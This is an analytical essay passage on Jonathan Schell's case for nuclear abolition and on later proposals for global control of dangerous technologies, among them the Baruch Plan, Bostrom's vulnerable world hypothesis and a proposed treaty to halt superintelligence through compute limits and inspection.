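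It is also doubtful that B could rearm in a month. *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (Ford, 2010) describes the trouble American laboratories had relearning how to make plutonium cores, and a special material for one type of warhead, after production had stopped. The country still owned thousands of warheads at the time. In a disarmed world, legislators would have to pay every year for skilled people and factories that produced nothing, and Ford suspects that dictatorships would find this easier than democracies. However, B would need only crude bombs that could threaten A's cities, and these are much easier to make than modern warheads.

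### Whose status quo?

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist and former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government, reviewed *The Abolition* in The New York Review of Books of June 14, 1984. Schell wanted "to freeze the status quo". Zuckerman asked whose status quo this was, who "we" were, and how "we" would preserve it. He said Schell had no answers. He called the proposal for an abolition agreement "frivolous nonsense", because presidents and prime ministers had been trying to reach agreement for thirty years.

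Zuckerman knew how hard that was, having sat with the British delegation in Moscow in 1963, when three governments agreed to ban some nuclear tests. They had hoped to ban all tests, but five years of technical talks had broken down over inspection. The Soviet Union would not let foreigners examine suspicious tremors on its territory, and American scientists kept thinking of new ways in which it might cheat.

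Clarke complained that Zuckerman had ignored Schell's main idea, that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could deter as well as the weapons themselves. Zuckerman replied that he had no answer to that argument, but that the nuclear powers would not dismantle their weapons, partly because no country could rearm in a month after getting rid of everything. His point about rearming is a real objection, but his claim that governments will refuse is only a prediction, and one of his grounds for pessimism soon weakened. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors on its soil in a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles.

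Schell's best answer to "whose status quo?" is that nuclear weapons had already frozen it. In 1984 the Poles could not expect NATO to free them by force, so an abolition agreement would not have taken away any real hope. It also would not have prevented peaceful change like that of 1989, when Poland got a non-communist prime minister without the intervention of a foreign army.

Zuckerman's other question, who would preserve the status quo, is harder to answer. The ability to rebuild nuclear weapons protects countries that have it, but it does much less for a country with no nuclear industry and a stronger neighbour. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the threat of a Ukrainian bomb some years later would have been a poor defence. In a disarmed world, other countries could have sent troops with less fear of nuclear retaliation, but Schell's agreement would not oblige them to. Without nuclear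 weapons, a war between Russia and NATO might also be more likely.

### A race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, whose slope Schell had discussed in 1982, returned to the subject twenty-five years after *The Abolition* in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, an essay for the journal Daedalus. Schelling (2009) asks what would happen if a major war broke out, or looked likely, after abolition. Nuclear weapons did not exist in 1939 but were invented, built and used by 1945, and countries in the next war would already know how to make them.

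He argues that every responsible government would keep some material hidden, because it would have to assume that others were too. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. As war approached, each government would rush to build weapons. The first to succeed might bomb its enemy's factories, kill its leaders, or demand that it let in inspectors and surrender, and it could describe any of these as self-defence. A dozen countries would therefore have plans to rebuild at a moment's notice and a list of other countries' factories to attack. He writes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that "any war could become a nuclear war."

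Alex Bollfrass (2009) replied directly to Schelling in *Freezer Burn, Part II* while working on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center. He thinks Schelling overrates a handful of bombs, because they can destroy cities but it takes armies to win a war, and the other powers could punish a violator with conventional forces. He also argues that countries would never have disarmed unless relations between them, above all between the United States and Russia, had already improved a great deal.

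Schell can't use that last point, even if it is true. His 1984 plan was attractive because it did not require the great powers to trust one another first. If it works only after they have become friends, it requires something like the political change he demanded in 1982. The claim about small numbers of bombs is also doubtful, since Japan surrendered within days of losing two cities to them, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet attack on its armies in Manchuria mattered.

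A better reply compares the harm each system would do if it failed. Schelling may be right that governments would be more nervous in a disarmed world, and even that someone would be more likely to use a bomb. But a nuclear war there would begin with a few crude weapons. Ten of them might kill several million people, while a war between the present Russian and American arsenals could lead to billions of deaths. It could take hundreds of the smaller wars to do the same harm, which is a strong reason to prefer disarmament for anyone who cares as much about extinction as Schell does.

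The reply fails if the war goes on long enough for both sides to rebuild large arsenals, which two industrial powers fighting for survival might do in a few years. Schell's plan depends on the fighting ending before then but contains nothing to end it. Schell himself raised this objection to keeping conventional arms in 1982, and he never fully answered it.

Schell later lost interest in the factories. In *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation in 2010, he said he was not proposing elaborate schemes of rearmament, because the conventional forces of the threatened countries "would surely suffice" against a cheat. He was now relying for enforcement on armies, which he had once wanted to abolish. He also wanted the law to treat building a nuclear weapon as a crime against humanity.

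### Sovereignty that states can share

Schell returned to sovereignty in *The Unconquerable World* (2003), a history of war and nonviolent resistance, where he no longer treats it as something a state either has or gives up. Following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, he distinguishes power that rests on force from power that comes from people acting together. Final command of an army is hard to divide, but people who cooperate can divide their power as they like, as Americans do between the federal government and the states. Nations could share some of this power with bodies above them.

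Schell's main example is the European Union. "Above all the Europeans have learned to live without full national sovereignty," he says in a 2003 interview with Melvin McLeod, *Jonathan Schell on the Choice We Face*. They have given up a significant part of it in what was once the most warlike region of the world.

Europe is a good example, but it does not fit the definition of sovereignty in "The Choice". European governments have pooled their power over trade, much of their law and, in many cases, their currency. They have kept their armies, and France has kept its nuclear weapons, so they have given up some sovereignty in the ordinary sense but almost none in Schell's. Yet war between France and Germany is now hard to imagine, which counts against the first premise of "The Choice", that independent states need war as their final means of settling disputes. More than twenty armed European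 states take their disputes to a court, although they have done so under American military protection and within one region.

David Moberg, reviewing the book for In These Times, doubted that the European model would work elsewhere. He thought it had probably depended on prosperity and on efforts to raise living standards in the poorer member countries, and he found that Schell paid little attention to economics. He also found little about how people might organise to get the wider programme adopted. Popular movements had overthrown dictators in Portugal and Indonesia, but they could not overthrow the international order in the same way. They would need to win over powerful governments, including the American one. Martin had raised a similar objection twenty years earlier, and Schell had not found a much better answer to it.

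### The record since 1982

In "The Choice", Schell wrote that disarmament "in isolation from political change cannot proceed very far" (p. 225). The change he was arguing for was the end of the system of sovereignty, but "political change" could also mean any large improvement in relations between governments. Whether events have borne him out depends on which meaning is used.

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons. As Schell recounts in The Nation, Gorbachev would agree only if Reagan dropped his plan for missile defences in space, and Reagan refused. Neither man offered to disband his army. How much this near miss proves is unclear, since the two had improvised the deal over a weekend and the other nuclear powers had no part in it. Still, two sovereign governments got much further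 than Schell would have expected in 1982, and they disagreed over missile defences, a question his 1984 plan had tried to settle by putting disarmament first.

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, went on to cut their combined nuclear arsenal by about five-sixths. A 2020 retrospective in The New Republic puts their total for 1986 at 64,000 warheads. By 2010, on Schell's figures, the United States and Russia had about 22,000. The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes widely used estimates, put the number at about 10,600 at the start of 2025, including some 2,600 awaiting dismantlement. Both countries kept their armies throughout these cuts and continued to use them.

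So disarmament went very far without any change in the system of sovereignty, which is the clearest evidence against "The Choice". Ordinary political change did accompany it, though. The steepest cuts came after 1989, when the Soviet Union lost control of Eastern Europe and then broke up. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts. Draper had said in 1982 that governments could do this.

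The ability to rebuild also played a part, much as Schell had suggested. Ford shows that successive American administrations have treated working factories as a substitute for some of the spare warheads they would otherwise store, though none of them proposed to let factories replace the whole arsenal.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It had made six by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and told the world about them in 1993. It kept its army, so at least one sovereign state did what Schell had said could not last. But South Africa no longer had much need for the bombs, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk was preparing to negotiate the end of white rule.

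In January 2007 George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn called in The Wall Street Journal for a world free of nuclear weapons. The first three had run the State Department or the Pentagon, and Nunn had been a leading senator on defence. In *The Old and New Shapes of Nuclear Danger*, published in The Nation, Schell called them "four archbishops of the cold war nuclear priesthood". The historian Martin Sherwin, who edited Schell's books, says in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin* that Schell's thinking underpinned their appeal. He may be overstating Schell's influence. The four cited Reykjavik, the spread of the bomb to new countries and the danger of terrorism, and they did not ask anyone to give up sovereignty.

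President Obama adopted their goal in Prague in 2009. The following year he signed New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each.

Countries without the bomb then tried to ban it themselves. In July 2017, 122 of them voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to make, own, use or threaten to use such weapons. It came into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

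The limits have since lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The nine nuclear powers had about 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, roughly 600 of them Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes Russia, China and North Korea as expanding their arsenals, and Wilson, Preble and Ruiz say in *Gambling on Armageddon* that the nuclear powers in general are rearming.

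The failure to reach zero gives Schell some support. The governments mostly gave up weapons that Draper had called redundant, and kept far more than they would need to destroy each other's cities. They may have stopped there because they feared that someone would cheat, in which case better inspection might take them further. But Schell argued in 1982 that governments also keep the weapons to protect their interests, and the war in Ukraine fits this explanation well. Russian leaders have repeatedly hinted that they might use nuclear weapons if NATO joined the fighting, and NATO has stayed out. Perfect inspection would not give them another way to keep NATO out.

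## Later proposals for global control of dangerous technologies

Schell came to think that his argument applied beyond nuclear weapons. When he died in 2014, he was working on a book about climate change, which he had described to his German publisher as a second *Fate of the Earth*. In *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*, van Munster and Sylvest (2021) credit him with seeing early that people could wreck the natural systems they depend on. They also find limits in his work. Nuclear weapons remained his main subject, and he wavered over whether extinction concerned only humans. The ideas he took from Hannah Arendt emphasize people because they rest on speech and language. He also gave less thought to institutions than the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who had concluded in the 1960s that the bomb called for a world state.

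Schell's neglect of institutions matters most to anyone who wants to apply "The Choice" to another technology. Somebody has to own or inspect the dangerous machines and deal with cheats, and Schell left others to work out how. Some people had already drawn up a plan for this in 1946, thirty-six years before his book.

### International ownership, 1946

In March 1946 five consultants to the American State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, recommended that the authority own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. The authority would also run the refineries and every plant that could make the explosive material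 for a bomb. Countries would be able to operate small research reactors under licence.

The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could enforce a promise not to build bombs. A uranium mine that supplies a power station looks much like one that supplies a weapons programme, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation: "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal" (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Atomic Archive). The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. Ford found an early version of weaponless deterrence in this plan.

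According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on openness and on cooperation between Washington and Moscow. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints, he listed the offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the authority's staff. He left the penalties to the negotiators, but insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Carnegie Endowment (2005) says this went much further than the report. Baruch wanted these measures because he thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

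The two sides disagreed about who should move first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while America still had the only bombs. A few days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which would have required the Americans to give up their bombs in return for a promise. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported the proposal by telegram.

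Removing the veto would have let a majority vote to punish the Soviet Union, but carrying out any serious punishment could still have meant war with it.

The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that the American administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had by mid-1946. They think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case, which is sensible because nobody knows how such a plan would fare between governments that wanted it.

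The plan would have taken a great deal of sovereignty in the ordinary sense, since a foreign body would have owned mines and power-producing reactors inside each country, but little in Schell's sense, because every state would have kept its army. Baruch was uneasy about limiting the plan to atomic weapons. He said that a country giving up its best weapon would want protection against other weapons too, and perhaps "against war itself". Schell widened his own plan in the same way in 1982.

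People who want to control artificial intelligence now often refer to the Baruch Plan of 1946. An online essay, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, compares it with the choice between racing to build superintelligent AI and pausing. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but describes the loss of sovereignty in arms control as "largely symbolic". That description does not seem to fit the Baruch Plan, under which foreigners would have run Soviet uranium mines.

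### Restraint without a world state

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the term "nuclear one-worldism" for the school of thought that holds that nuclear weapons require changes in world order. Schell fits this description. Members of the school disagree about what the changes should be. Albert Einstein wanted a world government, while Morgenthau thought a world state was the answer but out of reach. Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that security requires protection from both anarchy and a government that is too powerful, so he thinks a world state would replace one danger with another.

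Deudney's alternative is mutual restraint, under which nobody holds the decisive force that a world state would. Each government accepts limits on its weapons and helps hold the others to theirs. His historical model is the United States between the Constitution of 1787 and the Civil War, when the states kept their militias, the federal army was small, and the branches of government could block one another. The missile treaty of 1987 worked on a similar principle. American and Soviet inspectors each watched one of the other side's missile factories, with no higher authority commanding either side.

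Deudney also thinks nuclear weapons are bad for constitutional government, because one leader may have to decide within minutes whether to use them. Schell had made a related argument in *The Time of Illusion* (1976), his book on the Nixon presidency. According to van Munster and Sylvest, he thought the ideology of deterrence had helped weaken the checks on presidential power.

Under mutual restraint, states would keep their armies but could no longer build and ready nuclear weapons as they pleased. That is close to what Schell proposed in 1984, and much more achievable than what he wanted in 1982. But Deudney's model, the union of American states, broke down when the states could not settle their quarrel over slavery within it. They resorted to arms, as the first premise of "The Choice" would lead one to expect, and the war killed more than 600,000 people.

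### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the problem to any technology people might invent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do some harm too. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

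Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, the world cannot reliably solve its common problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Unlike Schell's 1982 argument, Bostrom's does not depend on the threat of extinction.

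| Bostrom's type | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | A small group can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states can cause devastation and have reason to | Whoever attacks first in a nuclear crisis wins |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people each do slight harm, and it adds up | The climate proves far more sensitive to carbon |
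| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | An invention carries a danger nobody has noticed | A physics experiment destroys the Earth |

Schell's nuclear world is closest to type 2a, because the danger comes from governments with something to gain or protect. His later remarks on climate change resemble type 2b. He said in 2007 that people can ruin the planet just by going on with ordinary life, without doing anything fanatical. His case against sovereignty applies less to climate change, because people don't burn coal to win wars.

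Schell's remedy would not work against type 1 dangers. If a bomb were as easy to make as Bostrom imagines, any of the world's eight billion people could make one, even if every army were abolished. Bostrom's remedy is preventive policing. In its extreme form, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers would step in when software detected someone preparing a massacre. For type 2 dangers, he proposes global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He does not say that governments should build all this now, and he recognises that a tyrant could misuse a surveillance system even if its builders meant to keep it switched off.

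Schell wanted his movement to stay nonviolent and decent, and would surely have hated the tags. Yet his rule that a possible extinction should be treated as certain seems to favour them, at least if an easy way to kill everybody might exist. The better way to defend liberty is to drop the rule and ask how likely such an invention is, what the surveillance would prevent, and who would oversee the officers. On present knowledge the case for universal tags is weak, because nobody has found such an invention, while the danger of a world state with that much power is plain.

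### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has produced a proposal much closer to a finished treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call on governments to halt work towards AI that is substantially better than people at all mental tasks. They think that nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and that it could wipe out humanity. The halt might last for decades.

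Scher and colleagues do not cite Schell, but like him they argue from the possibility of extinction. The political scientist Joseph Nye complained that Schell's move from a possible extinction to a certain one was "a verbal sleight-of-hand". Scher and colleagues do not treat extinction as certain. They use a 10 per cent chance, which readers can dispute, and argue that even this is far above the risks that governments accept from, for example, nuclear power stations.

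Developers make an AI model by training it, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect.

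To verify the limits, governments would track down the specialised chips that training requires. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Research is harder to check. Inspectors would interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. As in 1946, motive would not matter, and the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

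An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system. Both would have to agree to any surprise inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself, a veto Baruch had wanted to rule out. Each would therefore depend heavily on its own spies. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage the offender's computers or bomb them, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

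This might work against a weak country. Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Between the two leading members, however, Schell's 1982 argument counts against it. If China became convinced that an American company was secretly training a forbidden model in Texas, it could either protest or attack the territory of a nuclear power. The American government would have promised in advance not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but it might break that promise, as signatories of the 1928 pact broke their promise not to go to war at all.

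States would therefore give up very little sovereignty in Schell's sense under the treaty, which relies on their keeping the power to make war. The loss of sovereignty in the ordinary sense would be large and unequal. The United States and China would restrain each other roughly as Deudney recommends, while all other states would be bound by rules that only those two could change.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept this, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Schell also trusted that understanding would lead to action, and Martin's objection to that view still applies. In Global Governance Forum's *The Fate of the Earth and Jonathan Schell as A Historian* (2022), which takes from Schell the case for global institutions and collective security, Augusto Lopez-Claros recounts a story that supports Schell's view.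 Two well-placed Russians told Schell's hosts in Moscow that the Soviet Central Committee had printed a hundred numbered, secret copies of Schell's book, and that these had changed minds among senior officials. The story is second-hand, and those officials were also worried about a failing economy.

Governments are discussing much milder measures. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its aims as human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The proposal includes no ban and no body to enforce it. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls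 for global action* (2026).

### Where AI differs from the bomb

The authority proposed in 1946 would have taken over an industry that barely existed outside government. AI is already a major commercial technology, and private companies do most of the development. Zaidi and Dafoe list this difference among the reasons nuclear history may be a poor guide. A ban on larger models would cost those companies and their customers a great deal, even if the old models stayed in use. But AI's commercial value also gives the treaty's members one advantage, because they could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out.

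Large data centres are fairly hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and few factories can make the chips. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a data centre answering customers' questions looks from outside like one training a forbidden model. The consultants of 1946 met the same difficulty with uranium and decided that only international ownership would solve it. Scher and colleagues would leave the chips with their owners and put inspectors beside them, which is closer to the system the consultants rejected.

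More people would also need watching than in 1946, when one country had the bomb and governments ran the few programmes that mattered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough to interview, but tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

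The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on knowledge. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, and better design can reduce that amount only so far. Better methods keep reducing the computing needed to build an AI model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level that anyone would monitor. Sixteen H100 chips, running at their full theoretical speed, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of such progress, they could produce an equally capable model in under three months.

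This is why the treaty has to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that controlling computing power alone would still allow progress through data and better methods. Knowledge alone is not yet enough to rebuild dangerous AI, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and few of them can advance the field. But knowledge matters more each year, and these limits will weaken as AI does more of the research.

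Schell's weaponless deterrence does not transfer well to AI either. A country whose neighbour secretly builds ten atomic bombs can restore some balance by building ten of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The country that came second might never catch up. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, building a second one would not protect anyone from the first.

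Schell's older idea, that fear of extinction would stop people from cheating, fits AI better than it fitted the bomb. Unlike a ruler with ten secret warheads, a ruler who built a superintelligence that nobody could control would die with everyone else, so he has a selfish reason to hold back. But he has to believe the danger, and if he thinks his engineers can control the machine, he has a reason to build it first.
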